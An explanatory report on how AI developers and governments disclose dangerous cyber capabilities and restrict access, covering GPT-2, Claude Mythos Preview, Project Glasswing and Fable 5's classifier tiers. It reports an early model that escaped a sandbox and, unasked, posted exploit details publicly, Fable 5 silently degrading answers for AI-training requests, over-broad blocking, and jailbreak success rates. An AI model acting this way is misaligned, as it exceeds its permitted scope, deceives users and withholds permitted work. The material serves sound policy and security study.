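# Who decides what is disclosed about dangerous AI capabilities and how restricted models may be used

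## How dangerous capabilities are disclosed and model uses limited

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them before release, partly to see whether they could help criminals or hostile states. Sometimes the tests produce a dangerous-capability finding, which is evidence that the model can give substantial help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. For years, the developer usually decided alone who heard about the finding, who could use the model, and what they could do with it. California, New York and the European Union have since required some disclosure by law, and in 2026 the US government began to intervene in releases.

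What counts as "substantial" help is a judgement. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US reporting system, took its definition from a 2023 executive order on AI, which covered high performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security". The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for the proposal complained independently that definitions of this kind are too vague. Given a vague definition, developers may report everything because they fear liability, or little because they doubt their legal protection. Whoever judges whether test results meet the definition also makes the first decision about disclosure, since a result judged to fall short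 does not trigger a report.

Many of these abilities are dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, the same skill can help either an attacker or a power company find a security hole in the company's network. So developers and governments usually want to limit who has these abilities rather than eliminate them.

### Disclosure, access and use

A developer can change what it discloses about a model, who gets access to it, or which uses it allows without changing the other two. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into well-defended company networks. It could describe the ability in full in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, but give nobody outside the company access. It could instead sell the model to anyone without disclosing the finding. Or it could give hospital security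 teams access on condition that they attack only their own systems.

People often argue about disclosing a dangerous capability and restricting access to the model as if they were one decision. The fear that criminals would abuse a model is a reason to restrict access to it, but a weak reason to hide that the capability exists. However, when a developer reports frankly on a model it withholds, outsiders cannot check the report. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but limited the model to chosen partners under Project Glasswing. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, says that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, though Willison thought the caution was warranted in this case.

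In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) distinguished several levels of disclosure, from a basic result through detailed results, code, datasets and a trained model to an easy-to-use tool. Each helps different people. In their analysis, the attackers who gain most are those of moderate skill, who can apply what they read but could not have discovered it themselves. A one-line statement that a model can find flaws in web browsers would help such an attacker much less than a worked example.

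### Who might be told

Telling more people about a dangerous capability brings in more defenders but also makes a leak more likely. *Coordinated Disclosure* frames this trade-off in terms of the time defenders have to prepare, which lasts until attackers both know about the capability and can get a model that has it.

A company's own staff are usually the first to learn that its model has a dangerous capability, because they run the tests that detect it. They can pause training, delay the release, restrict access and tighten security around the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a careless or disloyal employee can leak the model itself as well as information about it.

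Outside evaluators can catch dangerous capabilities that a developer's own staff missed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, cases in which a dangerous ability goes undetected. They also note that evaluators may get little time, and that two had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an evaluator who has studied a model's defences knows where they are weak, which would help an attacker. Someone who works for several developers may also accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and audit trails can contain most of these risks.

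A government can do things no company can, such as order tests of rival models, harden public infrastructure, press DNA-synthesis companies to screen their orders, warn allies or impose export controls. But a hostile state could learn from a government leak which capability to build or steal. The government could also weaponise what it learns, and *Coordinated Disclosure* recommends that the US government signal credibly that it does not intend to do so.

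Affected firms, such as software vendors and grid operators, can fix the flaws, but to do so they need technical detail that would also help an attacker. Even a hint may now be enough for an attacker. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted a blogger who had set his own AI agents on an unpatched flaw, knowing only "roughly what it was about". The blogger found that they could work out the exploit before the public patch appeared.

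Paying customers can also act on a disclosure. A bank that has connected a model to its internal systems can narrow the model's permissions, add monitoring or delay an upgrade if it is told in time. But sending a confidential notice to thousands of customers is almost the same as publishing it, and some of those customers may be criminals.

Disclosing a dangerous capability to the public is itself harmful, because it tells attackers that the capability exists and is worth pursuing. It also lets independent researchers test the claim and work on defences, and gives legislators information they can act on. *Coordinated Disclosure* cites US congressman Ted Lieu, who said that being told to fear frontier models was no basis for a law and that he would need to know the actual threat.

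### The model from software security

Software security has handled a similar problem for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor confirms it and writes a patch, then the parties publish, and users install the fix. If the vendor does not reply, or if many vendors share the flaw, a coordinator may step in. CERT/CC, a US centre, often fills this role. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, which it publishes, describes the participants as repeatedly asking what they should do and "who else needs to know what, and when", until there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know. CERT/CC and other organisations dropped the older name, "responsible disclosure", because vendors and researchers each used the word "responsible" to accuse the other side.

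Disclosure deadlines keep vendors from ignoring reported flaws, and AI is making those deadlines shorter. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for serious flaws, had given vendors 90 days to write a patch and users 30 more to install it. In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not it had been patched. The wait would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. The main reason both give is that if one AI model can find a bug, another will probably find it soon. Silvanovich holds that the extra 30 days protected nobody because attackers can now work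 back from a patch to the flaw almost at once, but Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before it shares full technical details.

*Coordinated Disclosure* applies the scheme to AI. Developers, evaluators or independent researchers who find a dangerous capability report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government, and the coordinator alerts the agencies and companies able to respond. In the paper's example, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can attack critical infrastructure. The coordinator passes the report to the US cyber-defence agency, which checks the result and works with developers to use the same capability for defence.

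This seems a sound way to route messages, but acting on them is harder because a model's ability has no patch. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a software fix often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and spreads by automatic update. A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, but that covers only one company's model, so the repair has to happen wherever someone might use the ability. If a model finds software flaws, vendors can at least fix them one at a time, which was the idea behind Project Glasswing. Other abilities are harder to defend against. Some viruses have no vaccine, and when criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, they exploited the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which can't be changed overnight. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication does more harm than good in a larger share of cases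 in AI than in computer security.

Competition also makes disclosure difficult. Someone who reports a bug can set a date for publishing it, but a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can't control when competitors' models will have it too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported in September that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic had announced the same ability in Mythos Preview. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the researchers' simulated attempts. They write for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download.

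Researchers may doubt that secrecy achieves anything if others will soon have the same ability. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to set that doubt aside and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This is reasonable advice if the field can act together, but Zhipu's release suggests that in 2026 it cannot, and that withholding a model gives months in which to prepare.

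### GPT-2, the first large test

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs by predicting the next word, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. At first OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, releasing progressively larger versions and watching what happened.

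| 2019 | Largest version public (parameters) | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a technical paper; kept back the training code, the dataset and the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four sizes; began sharing the larger versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Published its model-sharing agreement and a first report |
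| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and a tool for detecting its text |

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected these figures.

Critics attacked both the decision and the way OpenAI had made it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that a few journalists had tried the full model while academics could not, and that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a risk assessment. It also rejected the analogy with responsible disclosure, which ends in publication, because OpenAI had set no date for publishing and no vendor could fix the problem of believable fake news. According to VentureBeat, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, argued that withholding the model hurt researchers with the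 fewest resources and did little to stop malicious copying. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking attention, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to start a norm.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University published a version to show how easy it was. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also planned to publish one, but OpenAI and other researchers persuaded him not to.

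In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extra training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for any of four extremist positions. In survey work by partners at Cornell University, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

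OpenAI's evidence on misuse is limited by where the company looked. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI monitored public forums, where it found discussion of spam and phishing but no working code. They acknowledge that state-backed groups, which are the most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse, are hard to observe. The absence of visible harm could equally mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous or that nine months' warning helped, and nobody ran a comparison to distinguish the two explanations.

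OpenAI chose the partners, judged the evidence and set the dates. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, pick who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

### Contracts, technical blocks and downloadable weights

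With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI stopped releasing model weights. Instead, it ran the model on its own servers and sold access through an interface, partly to pay for its research. Hosting a model lets its developer limit how it is used as well as who uses it, and developers do this in two main ways.

One way to limit how a model is used is by contract. A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with the model, and the developer can close the account of a customer who breaks it. This deters people with something to lose but does little to stop a thief using a false name, and the developer has to notice a breach before it can act.

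The other is technical blocking. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Classifiers also let a developer offer one model under two sets of permitted uses, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, and a security engineer testing her own network may meet many of these false positives. They also miss some dangerous requests. A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards is called a jailbreak.

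The technical blocks fail once people can download a model's weights. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the classifier, which is a separate program, and can train the refusals away, much as the Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2. A licence may still forbid the use, but the developer cannot see what these users do or cut them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) therefore proposes confining the most capable systems to hosted or similarly controlled access, with identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that once the weights are public, there is no longer a company in which a supervisor could be placed. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked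 after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

However, hosting disadvantages defenders, especially those abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that allied defenders need the same capabilities that justify restriction, and need them under their own control. A foreign hospital that relies on a hosted model to find its security holes can lose access if either the developer or the developer's government withdraws permission.

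## Claude Mythos Preview and the partners chosen to use it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a long account of how well the model could attack software, but gave access only to the partners in Project Glasswing, who were to use it for defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that this was the first time the company had published a system card for a model without putting that model on general sale.

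Anthropic wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for judging and limiting catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. Under the policy, it rated the risk of catastrophe low, including from chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic restricted the model largely because the model was so good at hacking, which staff saw after they began using an early version on 24 February. The company was discussing the model with US officials but didn't need their permission.

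### Test results

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack built on one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's technical report on the testing, says that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere the testers looked. Opus 4.6 nearly always failed to turn them into exploits, but Mythos Preview often succeeded. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) later gave this ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

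The clearest comparison used the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found ways to crash Firefox 147, and Mozilla, its developer, fixed the flaws in the next version. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave each model five attempts per category, 250 in all. To succeed, a model had to use a crash to make Firefox's JavaScript engine run the attacker's code and copy a secret file. Mythos Preview built a working exploit 181 times and got partial control in 29 more attempts. In an earlier version of the experiment, Opus 4.6 had built two exploits in several hundred attempts.

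Almost all of those 181 attacks used the same two bugs. The test setup also lacked Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that normally keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. When Anthropic repeated the test without the two bugs, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The gap between the models is real, but this test alone can't show how easily either would break into an ordinary user's computer.

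The researchers also tested Mythos Preview on current software. They put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a security vulnerability, and let it experiment. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to filter out trivial reports. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

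In FreeBSD, a related operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain file servers. It did this without human help after the first request. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for similar exploits in the evening and had them by morning. The model was also given a list of 100 publicly known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of those, which increases the risk to anyone slow to install updates.

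Mythos Preview failed at other tasks. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, it produced no exploit that worked from outside the machine. The exploits it did produce required the attacker to already have an account there. Outside testers reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which they thought would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defenders. The model did not complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems or find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

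The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a step up over earlier models, "in a landscape where cyber performance was already rapidly improving". The step up supports Anthropic's account of the model's ability, and the rapid improvement elsewhere suggests that other companies were not far behind.

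### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

The system card is about 245 pages long and includes some embarrassing episodes. In one, a tester asked an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several public websites.

Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all the vulnerabilities it had found, because over 99% were still unpatched on 7 April and attackers could have used the details. It promised to publish them within 135 days of telling the software's maker, which is the usual 90 days plus 45 for users to install the patch.

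Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published cryptographic hashes as a partial remedy. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can recover the document from the string or write a different document that produces the same string. Anthropic could therefore write up a vulnerability, publish only the write-up's string in April, and release the full text once a patch was out. Anyone could then run the text through the same function and, if the strings matched, know that Anthropic had that exact text in April.

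Until the write-up appears, however, a hash shows only that Anthropic has some file, and the researchers themselves pointed out that this file could be empty. In May the company opened a public dashboard and ledger for its findings in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once the software's maintainers have the report, and names the project only when the disclosure period ends.

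At first this gave outsiders little to check. The security company VulnCheck complained in June that the ledger had shown the same 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks, although Anthropic spoke of 88 published advisories. The FreeBSD flaw, which Anthropic had described in detail in April, was missing. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard included the FreeBSD flaw and the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries, but most were still only hashes with a date and sometimes a severity rating.

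### Choosing the partners

Anthropic chose the first partners itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. It describes more than 40 others only as organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". Anthropic gave no other criterion and announced no procedure for companies to apply or appeal. The choice is easy to understand, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in its code, everyone who installs the update gets the fix.

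Partners could use the model only for defensive security work, and Anthropic's ordinary usage policy still applied. Anthropic expected them to search their own code and the open-source code they relied on, examine compiled programs without the source code, and attack their own networks to find weak points. It also expected partners to share what they learned with each other where they could, and promised to publish a report within 90 days.

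Anthropic relied on vetting more than on technical blocks to keep partners within these limits. Its classifiers flagged requests with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm, as well as exploit development and routine vulnerability hunting. They did not block these requests, because Anthropic didn't want to obstruct the defenders it had invited. This approach is weak because people other than the vetted partners could gain access. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, by Lowenkron and Anderson for Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum had done so on the day of the announcement.

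Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they put into the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The Linux Foundation welcomed the project, but the software company Preset wrote that news of the Apache donation "landed with a thud in open source circles", and that the amount was only part of the reason.

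On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a more specific criterion for choosing partners, which was that a successful attack on their code had to be potentially catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model.

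### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the first partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had confirmed or fixed in total.

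In a separate search, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 91% to be real and confirmed 62% as high or critical. The model's severity ratings were confirmed less often than in the sample Carlini and colleagues had reported in April, in which contractors agreed exactly with the rating in 89% of 198 reports. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 of the serious flaws, and 75 had patches.

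The dashboard counts flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the May totals.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The November totals include flaws found by other Claude models. In May Anthropic explained the low number of patches by saying that the 90 days had hardly begun, that some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and that maintainers had too much to do. The first explanation no longer applies to the flaws Anthropic had reported by May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, more than 900 of the flaws would still have had no known patch in November, though some were probably duplicates, which Anthropic later removed from its count.

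Overwork is the more convincing reason. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, as saying that he was spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports, many of them good. Stenberg said this before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to trying to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. But by November Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, some at the maintainers' own request.

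Companies that fix their own code moved much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's newly released scanning product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These may have been easier flaws, but the contrast suggests that open-source projects lacked people to write and review patches more than they lacked access to the strongest model.

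### Those left outside

Choosing partners by how many people an attack on them would affect leaves out almost every small firm. A regional clinic benefits when its software suppliers fix their products, but nobody in Project Glasswing was looking for mistakes in the clinic's own network. Anthropic told such organisations to start with the models already on sale, and offered its scanning tools to qualifying customers on request. Security professionals could also apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which lifted some safeguards on its public models. In June, when Project Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

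Open-source maintainers could apply for access to Mythos Preview through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source, but they mostly encountered the model by receiving its bug reports.

Foreign governments and regulators had no right to access the model. AISI got it for testing, and Anthropic said in May that it would work with "US and allied governments" to add partners. Other foreign regulators and cyber-defence agencies needed Anthropic's consent, and soon faced objections from the White House as well. In October Anthropic moved Project Glasswing's members into an expanded version of the Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

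### Head start or marketing

The argument for restricting the model was that others would soon build similar ones, so the owners of important software should get time to prepare. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities by early May. The open-weight GLM-5.3 followed in September. That left a month, or at most five, to prepare, and hundreds of reported flaws stay open for longer. The extra time still helped companies like Mozilla and Cloudflare, which could fix the flaws they found, and Willison called giving it to trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off" for making everyone else wait.

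Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". In remarks quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared it to someone who announces they have built a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", but only if they pick you as a customer. Altman granted that some of the safety concerns were real, but he objected that fear is an effective way to justify keeping AI under the control of a few people who consider themselves trustworthy.

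Altman's use of the $100 million figure is a little unfair, since that was the value of the credits Anthropic gave away, not a fee for access. But the partners included some of the world's largest buyers of software, and they were to pay once the credits ran out. Altman is also a competitor, and OpenAI made a similar choice. At the end of April he announced that it was giving a cyber version of GPT-5.5 to "critical cyber defenders", which began an access scheme that OpenAI later expanded.

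The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a broader accusation in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calling the pattern "scare, hype, release" and tracing it back to GPT-2 in 2019. The GPT-2 announcement listed several people who later went to Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic did later offer a successor more widely, as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, so the later release is consistent with both its account and Marcus's.

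Anthropic answered the suspicion that it was exaggerating by saying that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. The British tests and Mozilla's patches are good evidence that the danger was real. They do not show whether Anthropic also enjoyed the publicity, but it could have enjoyed it and still been right about the danger.

Another objection is that a private company should not choose who gets protected. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, argued that companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security. Anthropic partly agreed. It kept the choice for itself for the time being, but when it launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the right place for such work "in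 the medium term".

### The White House objection

Amodei met officials at the White House on 17 April as the US administration sought wider government access to Mythos Preview, and both sides described the meeting warmly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). This was a change of tone, because the Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* lists the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, among the organisations that already had the model.

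On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to about 120. An administration official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg. Officials were concerned about security and also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. The Decoder names David Sacks, then an AI adviser to the president, among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional partners with the government (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

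Hashim pointed out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the expansion and no stated threshold for when it would try. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that risked damaging a relationship it was trying to repair. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". An organisation on the list of 70 could not appeal, because nobody had formally made a decision. By then, officials were considering an executive order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models, and an order followed in June.

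The expansion on 2 June included about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. Anthropic said it followed several weeks of close collaboration with existing partners, the security industry, maintainers and the US government. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that technology leaders at federal agencies still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model or use it on their own networks.

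## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two sets of permitted uses

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview mainly by choosing who could use it. With the model's successor, released on 9 June 2026, it relied much more on limiting what people could do. It sold the new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards that kept it from most work in biology and chemistry and from anything resembling a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and at first only partners in Project Glasswing could use it. For either version, customers paid $10 for every million tokens they put in and $50 for every million the model produced, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

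This design lets a programmer or a lawyer use the strongest model without asking for approval. But it also lets anyone send requests to a model that can build exploits, so the safeguards have to catch dangerous requests. In a post on 2 June, Anthropic said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for this, but on 9 June it called its own robust enough for general release. The earlier post also said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, and Anthropic seems to have given up some precision to launch. It admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes block harmless requests.

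### From request to fallback

When a user asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server, a classifier checks the request for signs of a cyberattack. It also checks Fable 5's output, because an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. If the classifier detects a problem, it stops Fable 5 from responding. The app then notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model when Fable 5 launched. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so it may also refuse. Businesses that connect their own software to the model have to set up this fallback themselves, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later version.

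Anthropic chose the fallback because it thought users would much prefer an answer from a weaker model to a refusal. The fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't do serious damage. CyberScoop pointed out that Opus 4.8 still had impressive cyber abilities, though its system card called it "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview".

Similar classifiers screen for requests about biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse.

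Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour rather than a single answer. They worked under a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for the weaknesses they report, and found none. In a separate test, Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing, so a patient attacker might well find one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them all, and aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

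Under one of the original safeguards, Fable 5 gave worse answers to users who asked for help with training frontier language models, without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called a model "categorically misaligned" if its answers get worse and the user is not told. Anthropic gave way the day after the launch and began visibly sending these requests to Opus 4.8. Its system card records the change in an entry dated 11 June. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the quick correction but thought it did not fully restore trust. His objection to the hidden safeguard is strong because users may rely on a deliberately poor answer when a refusal would have let them look elsewhere.

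### Four classes of cyber use

In July, after a government order had kept both models offline for almost three weeks, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. The list sorts requests into four classes. The second includes penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Class | Examples | Reason | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
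|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water plant; sending stolen data out of a network | Helps attackers far more than defenders, or is openly criminal | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Professionals do this every day, but it can do great harm without permission | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trustworthy users |
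| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Tends to help defence more than attack | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; taking malware apart to learn how it works | Improves security with almost no chance of abuse | Allow |

Some prohibited activities have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly practise evading detection to check that their alarms work. Anthropic still prohibits this because attackers use the same techniques so often and can do so much harm with them, though it may later move individual activities to another class.

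The boundary between high and low risk depends partly on what other companies' models can do. If many models can find a particular flaw, stopping Fable 5 from finding it mostly hinders the people who would fix it. If only Fable 5 can find it, answering the request would give an attacker help that no other model offers. A request can therefore move from high risk to low risk when a competitor releases a better model.

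This rule is hard to apply in advance, because a classifier can't easily predict from a request to check code whether the code contains a flaw that only Fable 5 would find. Anthropic later adopted a simpler rule. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the version released in September may look for software vulnerabilities but may not write exploits for them. The system card for Fable 5.1 specifies that this permission covers searching source code. The safeguards still redirect requests to search compiled programs, whose source code the user may not have.

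Work classed as benign may also be interrupted. Anthropic listed taking malware apart as benign in July, but in October its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned that the company's classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advised affected professionals to apply for special access.

### Permission that a classifier cannot see

A penetration tester and a criminal may type the same request, such as asking for a way to gain administrator rights on a hospital's server. Only the tester has a contract with the hospital, and the classifier can't check it because it is outside the conversation. A pasted copy wouldn't be proof, since the criminal could paste in a forgery. Anthropic describes the difference between the two cases as "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Anthropic could not answer that question from the text, so it blocked high-risk requests from every Fable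 5 user, including those with permission.

The alternative is to check people before they start, as Anthropic already did for its Opus and Sonnet models in the Cyber Verification Program. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers that also cover Mythos.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
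| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
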